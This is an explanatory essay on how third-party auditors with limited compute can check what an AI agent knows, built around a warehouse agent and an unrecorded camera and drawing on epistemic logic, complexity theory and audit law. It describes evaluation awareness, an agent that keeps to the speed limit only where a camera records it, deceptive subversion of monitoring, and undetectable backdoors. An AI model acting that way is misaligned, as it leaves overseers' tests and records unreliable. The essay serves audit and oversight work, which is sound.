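# How auditors with limited compute can verify what an AI system knows

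## What an auditor of an AI system's knowledge has to establish

In an audit of an AI system's knowledge, someone outside the company that built the system tries to find out whether it knows a particular fact about its surroundings, such as whether a camera is recording or whether its task is a test. Such audits draw on the logic of knowledge, the theory of how much computation a problem requires, and practical methods for testing and inspecting neural networks. Under several natural definitions of "knows", an exact answer can require more computation than any auditor could carry out. Much of an auditor's work is therefore choosing a claim that can be supported by a check they have enough compute to run.

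A hypothetical warehouse uses an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions by itself, to move pallets between aisles. Each aisle has a camera. The agent's instructions are to deliver quickly, keep to a speed limit, and avoid any aisle whose camera is off, because nobody would see an accident there. The camera in aisle 4 is off. The warehouse's insurer hires an outside auditor and gives them one week and a fixed budget for queries and computing time to determine whether the agent knows that the camera is off.

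The insurer has reason to ask whether the agent can tell when a camera is off, because footage is its only evidence of how the agent drives. The footage is a fair sample if the agent cannot tell, but an agent that can might keep to the speed limit only where a camera would record it, and a year of clean footage would then mean little. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, describes the same difficulty with safety tests, where a model that is capable of deception and recognises a test may try to appear benign during it and then behave differently in use. This recognition is usually called evaluation awareness.

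### Who the auditors are

A third-party auditor is a person or body, independent of the developer, who checks claims about an AI system. The reason for using outsiders is the same as in accounting and product testing, where a company that checks its own work has an interest in the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise than an internal review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable systems, in which outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify the developer's safety and security claims. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance. By its account, current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only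 at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor working now therefore takes some of the evidence on the company's word and should state which part.

Demand for this work is growing. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also promised to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). California's voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, announced in September, takes effect in January 2027 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s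 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Illinois has enacted the first US state law that requires large AI developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

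The Illinois audit concerns compliance with the Act, so questions about a model's knowledge arise only indirectly. One kind of "critical safety incident" in the bill is a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. To apply the clause, somebody has to distinguish conduct inside a test from conduct outside it, and a model that can also tell the difference can make the tests unreliable by behaving differently during them.

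AI auditing is still a new practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked for clearer standards next time on what assessors and the public get to see. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what their designers want them to measure. Testing what a system knows is difficult even before the evaluation is built, because "knowledge" has several meanings and a test for one can miss the others.

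### Three meanings of "knows"

The symbol φ stands for the fact "the camera in aisle 4 is off". A *state* is a full description of the warehouse at one moment, and L(s) is everything the agent has received and stored in state s. If L(s) = L(t), the agent cannot tell s from t.

**Possible-worlds knowledge** goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. The agent knows φ if φ holds in every state compatible with what it has observed:

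K(φ) holds at s if and only if φ is true at every state t with L(t) = L(s).

Suppose the agent's memory holds a rota that lists circuit C as dead from 2 to 3 a.m. and a wiring table that puts the aisle 4 camera on circuit C, and that both records are always accurate. At 2:30 the camera is off in every state compatible with those records, so K(φ) holds. This is true even if the agent has never combined the two records, because the definition depends only on the information the agent has. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, calls this implicit knowledge and contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which the agent can actually compute and use.

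**Algorithmic knowledge** is a general way to define the explicit kind. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed it in 1994, and Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, set it out in the form that follows. The agent has a procedure A, which takes a fact and the agent's stored information and always stops with one of the answers "Yes", "No" or "?". Then:

X(φ) holds at s if and only if A(φ, L(s), s) = "Yes".

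The second s is there because the procedure may consult the world directly, for example by reading a distance sensor. "No" means that the agent does not know φ, and "?" means that the procedure cannot determine whether it does. Both count as a lack of algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* first explains "No" as the agent computing that φ is false, but its definition of a correct procedure returns to "does not know". An auditor who puts questions to a chatbot should decide beforehand which meaning applies, since "No" in reply to "Is the camera off?" ordinarily means that the camera is on.

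In Pucella's version of the procedure, the agent applies deduction rules to its observations. One rule might let it conclude "the camera is off" from "circuit C is dead" and "the camera runs on circuit C". An agent without that rule never reaches this conclusion, even though it has both premises in memory.

So far, a procedure could return "Yes" to everything. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if its definite answers are correct, so that it returns "Yes" only where K(φ) holds and "No" only where K(φ) does not. To rely on a claim of algorithmic knowledge, an auditor needs both the "Yes" and some reason to think the procedure is sound.

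Language models make this harder because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Halpern and Pucella handle random procedures by treating the sequence of coin tosses as another input, which gives "Yes" a definite probability at each state. They show that a "Yes" from a highly reliable procedure does not by itself make φ probable. Suppose the camera is off one night in a hundred, and the agent answers "Yes" on 95 percent of the nights when it is off and 5 percent of the nights when it is on. Over 10,000 nights, that gives 95 correct "Yes" answers and 495 wrong ones. A "Yes" is still evidence, since it raises the probability that the camera is off from 1 percent to about 16 percent, but how far to believe it depends on how often the camera is off.

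An agent has **behavioural knowledge** of φ if its actions depend on φ in the way that success at its tasks requires, regardless of what it could answer about φ. The test uses pairs of states, s and t, that are alike except that the camera is off in s and on in t, and in which the task calls for different routes. The agent has behavioural knowledge of φ to the extent that it takes the right route in both states.

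An agent acts only on what it has received, so if L(s) = L(t), it must act the same way in s and t (or with the same probabilities, if it acts partly at random). If its behaviour differs between s and t, that proves some information about the camera reached it. This does not prove K(φ), because the camera may be on in a third state that looks the same to the agent as s.

"Success at its tasks" also needs a definition. Suppose the agent breaks the speed limit in aisle 4 only when the camera is off. Its driving depends on φ, though nothing in its instructions calls for that. This dependence is exactly right if success means "deliver quickly without being caught on film". The auditor has to specify the measure of success, and should try some that the owner never wrote down.

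The camera comes out differently under the three definitions, depending on what the agent has and does:

| The agent's situation at 2:30 a.m. | Possible-worlds | Algorithmic | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rota and wiring table settle the matter, but the agent never combines them and drives through aisle 4 | knows | does not know | does not know |
| It combines them and answers "Yes" when asked, but its route planner never uses the answer | knows | knows | does not know |
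| It has no rota. It goes round aisle 4 whenever the camera's indicator lamp is dark, and the lamp occasionally burns out by itself | does not know | does not know | knows |

In the lamp case, an auditor could truthfully report that the agent's observations do not settle whether the camera is off, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that the footage is a fair sample, when in fact the agent has a very good clue about the camera and acts on it. Possible-worlds knowledge is all or nothing, so an agent that is 99 percent sure counts as not knowing.

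### Logical omniscience

Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the chain of reasoning. Hintikka named this the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose K(φ) and K(φ ⇒ ψ) hold, where φ ⇒ ψ means "if φ then ψ". Then φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true in every compatible state, so ψ is too, and therefore K(ψ) holds. The agent also knows every logical truth because logical truths hold in all states. Halpern and Pucella note that no change to the relation of indistinguishability removes either property. They conclude that the definition suits only "ideal knowers" and is wrong for agents with limited computing power.

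In an extreme version of the warehouse example, a security contractor publishes a number N, the product of two thousand-digit primes, and a rule that the camera will be switched off tonight if the smaller prime ends in 3. The agent has both N and the rule. Only one pair of primes multiplies to N, so the camera's status is the same in every compatible state, and the agent "knows" whether it is off. To find out, the agent would have to factor N, and no published method can factor a number this large on an ordinary computer. Adversaries who cannot factor large numbers are a standard example in this literature for the same reason. An auditor who reported that the agent knows whether the camera is off would be correct by the definition but would badly mislead the insurer.

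Halpern and Pucella compare four repairs. The first lists the sentences the agent knows. The second adds a condition of awareness, so that an agent with no concept of a camera cannot know anything about cameras. The third lets the agent consider "impossible worlds", in which logical truths can fail. The fourth is algorithmic knowledge. All four can describe the same states of knowledge if the formalism allows an agent to regard no world as possible. If the agent must regard at least one world as possible, the four differ in which states they can describe, and the choice between them depends on the application. Algorithmic knowledge is attractive to an auditor because it refers to a procedure, which the auditor can run and time, and whose resources the auditor can limit.

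The possible-worlds definition counts an agent as knowing too much, but it is still useful for establishing what the agent does not know. If K(φ) fails, no sound procedure can return "Yes", no matter how much computing power the agent acquires or how cleverly anyone questions it. Failure of X(φ) is a weaker finding because it applies only to one procedure with its current resources.

### Knowing, not knowing, and knowing nothing more

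Clients may ask an auditor to support any of three claims: that the system knows φ, that it does not know φ, or that it knows nothing relevant beyond a given list. The amount of evidence each claim needs depends heavily on the definition of knowledge in use.

Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent knows φ, here that the camera is off, if φ is true in every state compatible with its inputs. To show that the agent does not know φ, an auditor therefore needs only one compatible state in which the camera is on. In the lamp example, the auditor only has to describe a night when the bulb has burnt out and the camera is running, and check that the agent would receive the same inputs as on a night with the camera off.

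Under the other two definitions, ignorance tends to be harder to establish than knowledge. A few well-matched pairs of nights can show that the agent's route depends on the camera. To show that nothing the agent does depends on the camera, the auditor would have to cover every situation in which a dependence might appear. Under the algorithmic definition, a single "?" from the procedure is enough in theory to establish ignorance, but a language model does not come with one labelled procedure for answering questions. A different wording, a worked example or more time to reason may produce a "Yes" after the first attempt fails, and even after a hundred failures the next attempt might succeed. The model may also withhold the answer.

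The claim that the system knows nothing more is the most demanding of the three. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the facts on the list and R the set of relevant facts. The claim is then:

for every ψ in R, if K(ψ) holds, then ψ follows from φ₁, …, φₙ.

The claim that an agent knows nothing beyond a given list has to be limited to a specified subject R, because the agent's memory also holds order numbers and battery readings that nobody listed. In a warehouse with 30 cameras, R might consist of all statements about which cameras are on, and the list might contain only the fact that every aisle has a camera. The claim is then true only if every pattern of cameras on and off occurs in at least one state compatible with the agent's observations. If one pattern never occurs, the agent knows that this pattern is not the actual one, which is not on the list. There are 2³⁰ patterns, a little over a billion. Sometimes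 a short argument can replace checking them all, for example when nothing the agent receives has any connection with the cameras or their power supply, but real systems are seldom separated so cleanly.

### How fast the work grows

Whether an auditor can carry out a check depends more on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem than on the speed of today's computers. Suppose n switches, each on or off, describe a state of the warehouse. A method takes *polynomial time` if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It takes *exponential time* if each added switch multiplies the number of steps. Going through all 2ⁿ states takes exponential time because each added switch doubles the number of states.

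An auditor who can check a billion states per second can check about 6 × 10¹⁴ in a week, enough to cover every setting of 49 switches. Fifty switches take 13 days, and 60 take more than 36 years. Doubling the hardware adds one more switch in the same time. At the same speed, a method that needs n³ steps for n switches handles 60 in well under a millisecond. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" and define a *compute-bounded* auditor as one limited to polynomial time. The stand-in is imperfect, since a method that needs n²⁰ steps is polynomial but impractical, but it doesn't depend on the price of chips.

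Between the plainly easy and the plainly hopeless lie some classes of yes-or-no problems that come up constantly in this subject:

- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that one can check in polynomial time. "Is there a compatible state in which the camera is on?" is of this kind when checking a single state is easy. The state itself is the certificate. Finding it may take a very long search.
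- **coNP** is the mirror image, with short certificates for "no". "Is the camera off in every compatible state?" belongs here: one exception disproves it, but a "yes" has no obvious short proof.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP and coNP. Many questions about games with alternating moves belong to it, of the form "is there a move for me such that, for every reply, there is a further move…".

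A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. Pucella shows that deciding whether a formula about one agent's implicit and explicit knowledge can be true is NP-complete, no harder than for ordinary propositional logic. With several agents, who can know things about what the others know, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. These results concern formulas in general, while an audit concerns one particular system, but exact checks of a particular system fall into the same classes under several definitions of knowledge.

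Such results describe the worst case. If a problem is coNP-complete, no known method solves every instance quickly, but many instances may still be easy. If the warehouse had given the agent a field labelled "aisle 4 camera: off", the auditor could have just read the field. However, a developer who wanted to frustrate an audit could build a hard instance on purpose, as the contractor did with N.

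### What the auditor can see

Most AI systems that auditors will examine are *neural networks*, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it transforms inputs into outputs; the Illinois bill defines them in nearly the same words. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same between queries, the activations change with every input, so if the network has registered tonight's power cut, they should contain a trace of it.

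*Black-box access* lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also counts the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, as part of white-box access. The paper describes intermediate kinds of access too. *Grey-box access* reveals part of the model's interior, such as the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. *De facto white-box access* lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights, which may suit a developer worried about theft. The paper uses *outside-the-box access* to mean access to information about the system's development and deployment, such as source code, training data and documentation.

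Definitions of "white-box access" vary. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code, while Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box access. If a finding mentions only "white-box access", the reader can't tell what the auditor saw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for every audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues stress that this minimum can rule out little, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the conclusions depend on which ones the auditor thought of.

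In the warehouse example, an auditor with black-box access can ask the agent about the camera and, if the auditor can also stage situations, watch which way it drives. White-box access lets the auditor search the activations for the camera's status, even when the agent's answers and routes don't reveal it. Neither kind of access is enough to establish possible-worlds knowledge, which depends on what information the agent's sensors and records carry. The weights don't show that the rota reaches the agent every evening, or that the indicator lamp sometimes burns out while the camera keeps running. To find that out, the auditor needs the deployment records and the building's wiring plan, and studying them for an afternoon may cost less than an hour of computing.

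## How hard an exact check is

A small version of the camera question fits on half a page and already contains the main difficulty. Suppose that three switches, x₁, x₂ and x₃, determine whether the camera in aisle 4 has power. The building's controller cuts the power whenever at least one of four rules applies:

- Rule 1: x₁ is on and x₂ is off.
- Rule 2: x₂ is on and x₃ is off.
- Rule 3: x₃ is on and x₁ is off.
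- Rule 4: all three switches are on.

The fact φ, "the camera in aisle 4 is off", is then a formula in three yes/no variables that is true whenever at least one rule applies. The agent has the rules in memory but cannot read any of the switches, so all eight settings are compatible with its observations. Under the possible-worlds definition, K(φ) holds if φ is true in all eight.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Rule that applies | Camera |
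|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | none | on |
| off | off | on | 3 | off |
| off | on | off | 2 | off |
| off | on | on | 3 | off |
| on | off | off | 1 | off |
| on | off | on | 1 | off |
| on | on | off | 2 | off |
| on | on | on | 4 | off |

The agent does not know that the camera is off, because the camera runs when all three switches are off. If an electrician adds a fifth rule that cuts the power in that setting too, the camera is off in every setting and K(φ) holds. Because one extra rule can reverse the answer, an auditor cannot rely on a general impression of the list.

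A *tautology* is a formula that is true under every assignment. When the agent's observations rule nothing out, it knows φ exactly when φ is a tautology. For any formula F in n variables, one can describe a warehouse with n switches whose controller cuts the camera's power whenever F is true, and the description is hardly longer than F. A fast method for working out what the agent in that warehouse knows would therefore also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, which is a coNP-complete problem. This kind of translation, called a *reduction*, shows that the knowledge question is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The question is also in coNP, because if the agent does not know φ, some setting leaves the camera on, and an auditor who has that setting can confirm it in one pass through the rules. Deciding K(φ) is therefore coNP-complete.

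With 300 switches instead of three, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings. An auditor who checks a billion settings per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to finish.

Most agents observe something. If the formula O describes what the agent's observations establish, K(φ) holds exactly when "if O then φ" is a tautology, so the auditor still has to check for a tautology. But every switch the agent can read halves the number of settings left to check. If it can read 260 of the 300, about a trillion settings remain, and the auditor can go through those in 18 minutes. The search time depends on how many relevant things the agent does not observe, and the auditor can often get that number from a wiring plan before starting the search.

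*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies the same reduction to safety. It turns a formula into a policy (a rule that assigns an output to every input) that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. Checking that a policy is never unsafe is therefore also coNP-complete, and a single unsafe input is a short certificate that the policy fails.

The table above was easy to read once it existed. For finite models that list every state, *Knowing How to Plan* (2021) shows that an algorithm can decide even whether an agent knows *how* to bring something about, in time polynomial in the number of states. It does this by searching for a plan that is sure to work even though the agent cannot tell some states apart. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026), measuring by the number of states can greatly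 understate the work, because n yes/no variables can describe exponentially many states, and practical verification programs start from the short description. The paper cites an older result that deciding whether a group of agents can force an outcome in a single step takes polynomial time on a listed model but is PSPACE-complete on a compact description. An auditor who reads that a check runs in polynomial time should find out whether that means polynomial in the number of states or in the length of the description.

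### Which answer has short evidence

For the four-rule warehouse, the setting with every switch off is by itself a complete certificate that the agent does not know. With 300 switches, such a certificate is still only a list of 300 on/off values, however long it took to find.

Knowledge has no such certificate in general. Some tautologies do have short proofs, and an auditor may be lucky. But nobody has found a system of proof in which every tautology has a short one, and most theorists believe that none exists. (A more powerful party can sometimes convince the auditor by answering a series of questions, but that takes a second party.)

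Under the behavioural definition the reverse is true. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a system to reveal or use what it knows, such as a question, a staged situation or some extra training. If one elicitation brings out actions that depend on the camera in the right way, the auditor has shown that the system has the knowledge, and the record of that elicitation is a certificate that others can check by repeating it. Luck is easy to rule out, because an agent that chooses between two routes at random will get ten matched pairs of nights entirely right only about once in a million attempts. No such record can certify ignorance, because an elicitation the auditor hasn't tried might still succeed.

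| Definition | Enough to show that the agent knows | Enough to show that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible-worlds | φ is true in every compatible state | one compatible state in which φ is false |
| Behavioural | one successful elicitation | the failure of every elicitation |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the behavioural half of this as a general difference between safety research and the rest of the field. Most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, but safety research has to show that nobody can make the system do certain things, even under pressure. The paper recommends treating such claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests. Yao proves the bleaker result that, for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input. This establishes only that such a policy exists and gives no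 reason to think that the warehouse agent is one.

Algorithmic knowledge looks easier to check than either, since running the agent's procedure once gives its answer. Proving that the procedure is sound is still hard, because in general the auditor must consider every state the agent might be in, although a single unjustified "Yes" is enough to disprove it.

Possible-worlds ignorance and behavioural knowledge are the two findings that are easy to establish. For the agent that watches the indicator lamp, an auditor could establish both in an afternoon with one burnt-out bulb and a few matched nights. The insurer wants a finding that is harder to establish, that the agent cannot tell when a camera is off. If the auditor finds from the wiring that nothing the agent receives depends on the camera, the auditor can support that claim without trying every elicitation.

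### Knowledge over time

The examples so far gave the agent information from a single moment. A real agent drives all night, and something it received at 1 a.m. may settle a question at 2:30.

*Temporal logic* describes behaviour over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A typical formula is "whenever the aisle 4 camera goes off, the agent eventually leaves the aisle". *Model checking* means deciding whether every possible run of a system satisfies such a formula. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give the standard result that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. These formulas describe only what happens and have no operator for "knows".

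Bollig then applies the possible-worlds definition to the agent's whole history instead of its current memory. The agent knows φ at step k if φ holds at step k in every run of the system that would have given it the same observations up to that point. An agent of this kind has *perfect recall*, which *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* describes as a local state that encodes everything that has happened so far from the agent's point of view. Such an agent needs an unbounded number of local states in general, because it can have infinitely many different histories. A software agent that keeps a complete log comes close to perfect recall, as long as the log is not truncated.

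To decide what the agent knows, Bollig constructs a monitor that maintains a *belief set*, the set of all states the system could be in given the observations so far. After each observation, the monitor computes which states could have followed and produced it. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state in the set. A system with N states has 2ᴺ possible belief sets, so one "knows" in the formula adds one exponential to the size of the construction. For a formula such as "the agent knows that the supervisor knows", the construction has to treat belief sets as states and form sets of those, and each further layer repeats this step. If we ignore smaller factors, a system with five states gives 32 sets for one layer, about 4.3 billion for two, and a number with more than a billion digits for three. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for every formula, and theorists call such a problem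 *non-elementary*. Bollig notes that better bounds exist for restricted kinds of formula.

The computation grows exponentially when the question covers every night that could occur. Auditors usually ask a narrower question, which can take far less computation. Suppose the auditor has a listed model of the warehouse and a log of what the agent received on one particular night. To find out whether that information settled the camera's status at 2:30, the auditor only has to update one belief set from the start of the shift. With 10,000 states, each update involves at most a hundred million transitions, which takes a fraction of a second.

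Two of Bollig's general questions are close to what the insurer cares about. A secret event is *opaque* to an observer that can never come to know that it has happened. The insurer hopes that a camera failure is opaque to the agent, and to confirm this the auditor has to show that every run with a failure looks to the agent like some run without one. The opposite property is *diagnosability*, where the observer does find out. In one of Bollig's examples, a visible signal always follows a hidden fault, but the delay can be of any length. If the cameras worked like this, the agent would eventually learn of any failure, but not necessarily within an hour or any other fixed time. A claim about an agent's knowledge over time should therefore include a time limit.

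What one observer knows about another's knowledge also matters in practice. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions joined by bridges and one-way checkpoints. A control station has sensors at the bridges and the red checkpoints, and it sends the robot a message only when it is certain that the robot has reception. An intruder has sensors at the bridges and the blue checkpoints, and it can intercept the message if it is certain that the station is certain the robot has reception.

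If the robot takes the shortest route, over one bridge, both the station and the intruder detect the crossing, and the intruder succeeds. A longer route takes the robot through a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one, so the station can work out where the robot is. The intruder detects only the blue checkpoint and the bridge. It would detect the same things on a different route that leaves the station unsure where the robot is, so the message is safe.

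In the warehouse, such a question would be whether the agent knows that the night supervisor knows which cameras are off. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking would need to know whether the supervisor knows this. Cui and colleagues give a general algorithm for these questions that runs in doubly exponential time, and they reduce this to single exponential time for some types of question. These are upper bounds, so a faster method may exist.

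### Neural networks

With white-box access, the auditor can also ask exact questions about the network itself. In a *ReLU network*, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The standard verification problem is to decide whether any input in a given region produces an output in another given region, where both regions are bounded by linear inequalities. An auditor can put the camera question in this form by placing two copies of the network side by side, giving them inputs that differ only in the indicator lamp, and asking whether their steering outputs can differ by more than a set amount. A pair of inputs that makes the outputs differ by more than that amount is a certificate that the steering depends on the lamp.

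*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that this verification problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most four units in each hidden layer, so keeping a network narrow does not rule out hard cases. NP-completeness guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. The claim that *no* input in the region sends the agent down aisle 4 is a coNP claim, and has no short certificate in general.

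The number of steps makes a bigger difference than the width. A controller runs over and over, and each action affects what it receives next. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version, in which a network's output becomes its next input and nothing else comes in from outside. They ask whether the network can reach a given region within T steps. The answer depends on how the problem's description records T:

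- If it uses one mark per step, so that a million steps make for a long description, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it uses binary notation, where a million takes only 20 digits, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time.
- With no limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

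This is a good reason for an auditor to ask about one eight-hour shift instead of everything the agent will ever do.

Language models are mostly *transformers*, networks in which each position in a text draws on other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified kind with *unique hard attention*, where each position draws only on the position with the highest score. The paper treats a transformer as accepting or rejecting each text. Deciding whether a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory, and under standard assumptions its complete problems take at least doubly exponential time. The second problem matters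 to an auditor who wants to show that a model with access to camera data behaves exactly like a copy without it.

The proof relies on the fact that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can implement a counter that runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ. The shortest text that the transformer accepts may be about that long, so even a "yes" may have no short certificate. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their results also hold for arithmetic with a fixed number of bits per value, which real hardware uses. But a deployed model also has a maximum input length. If the auditor asks only about texts within that limit, an accepted text is a certificate of manageable size, and the question of whether one exists is back in NP. That is still hard in the worst case, though far less so than EXPSPACE.

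Finding the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour is hard in the same worst-case sense. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hold a secret about the model that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals. An auditor who does not trust the trainer therefore needs evidence about how the model was trained, as well as the weights.

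### From the worst case to the system under audit

These are worst-case results, so a particular list of rules may still be easy to check, even with 300 switches. If every rule cuts the power only when at least one switch is on, as in the four-rule warehouse, the camera runs when all the switches are off, and the auditor has the answer after reading the list once. If one rule cuts the power whenever switch 12 is on and another cuts it whenever switch 12 is off, the camera is always off and the other 299 switches don't matter. Some networks are likewise easier to check than others. Bournez and colleagues name several programs, among them Marabou and α,β-CROWN, that give exact answers to the ReLU verification question even though it is NP-complete. If the usual assumptions are right, no such program can be fast on every network, but an auditor only needs it to finish on the network being audited.

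Those assumptions are unproved for much of the ladder. Nobody has shown that NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems lack polynomial-time methods. The belief rests largely on decades of failed attempts to find any. (The results higher up are firmer. Theorists have proved that NEXP-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, and undecidability is a theorem.)

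Decades of failure to find a faster algorithm are imperfect evidence that none exists. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hardness assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered. One assumption was that deciding whether three out of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the work, ignoring constant factors.

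The October result does not make the camera problem easier. A setting leaves the camera on only if every rule has at least one condition that fails. Finding such a setting is the satisfiability problem for formulas in conjunctive normal form, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams list among the problems that their algorithm does not speed up. No known method solves it in even 1.99999ⁿ steps for n switches. A method that took 1.9ⁿ steps would be a huge advance in the field, but it would still need about 4 × 10⁸³ steps for 300 switches. A polynomial-time method could need far fewer, but nothing in the October result suggests that one exists.

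An auditor has the most room to compromise on exactness. Suppose only one of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings leaves the camera on. The agent then fails the possible-worlds test, but the insurer would not care, because for every practical purpose the camera is off. An auditor who checks about 3,000 settings at random and finds the camera off in all of them can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one setting in a thousand leaves it on. The required sample size does not depend on the number of switches.

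Yao argues that tolerating some error does not help, since checking remains coNP-complete as long as the tolerance is smaller than the smallest non-zero error rate the system could have. With 300 switches, that rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, so the theorem applies only to tolerances below that. Yao nonetheless places a tolerance of one in a billion inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. This seems backwards. By Yao's own formula, the threshold shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive, so a tolerance of one in a billion is even further outside the region for a more complex system. Checking to that tolerance still takes about three billion samples, which means three seconds if each sample is a setting of the switches and 95 years if each is a one-second query to a large model, run one after another. But an auditor can reduce that time by using more machines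 or a looser tolerance.

Some writers conclude from the hardness results that verification cannot provide the guarantees people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even with a fixed definition of alignment, it is generally infeasible to certify that a complex system meets it under open-ended conditions of use. The paper cites the PSPACE, NP and EXPSPACE results above, along with evidence that monitoring and training leave gaps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly general AI systems infallibly, completely and in feasible time. Its proof relies partly on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

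Both papers make concessions that matter to an auditor. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Melo and colleagues (2025) argue in reply to such results that a finite system can in principle be checked exhaustively if it is certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single fixed system but notes that the check may be infeasible in practice, and objects that the guarantee does not carry over once the system modifies itself. An audit doesn't need that broader guarantee, because it concerns one version of one system. The finding should name that version and lapse when the developer retrains the model.

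Großmann also argues against settling for approximate guarantees, because rare failures add up over millions of uses and can spread when systems copy themselves or interact. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days. This is a serious objection to relying on a low failure rate to prevent catastrophe, but a weaker one to a finding about what a system knows. If the agent can tell that a camera is off on one night in a million, the footage is still a fair sample of how it drives. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that people can accept the risk that remains after safety measures if it is limited and justified and if its assessment stays open to revision. An auditor can meet the same conditions by stating the tolerance, explaining why it suits the client's purpose, and saying what new evidence would reopen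 the finding.

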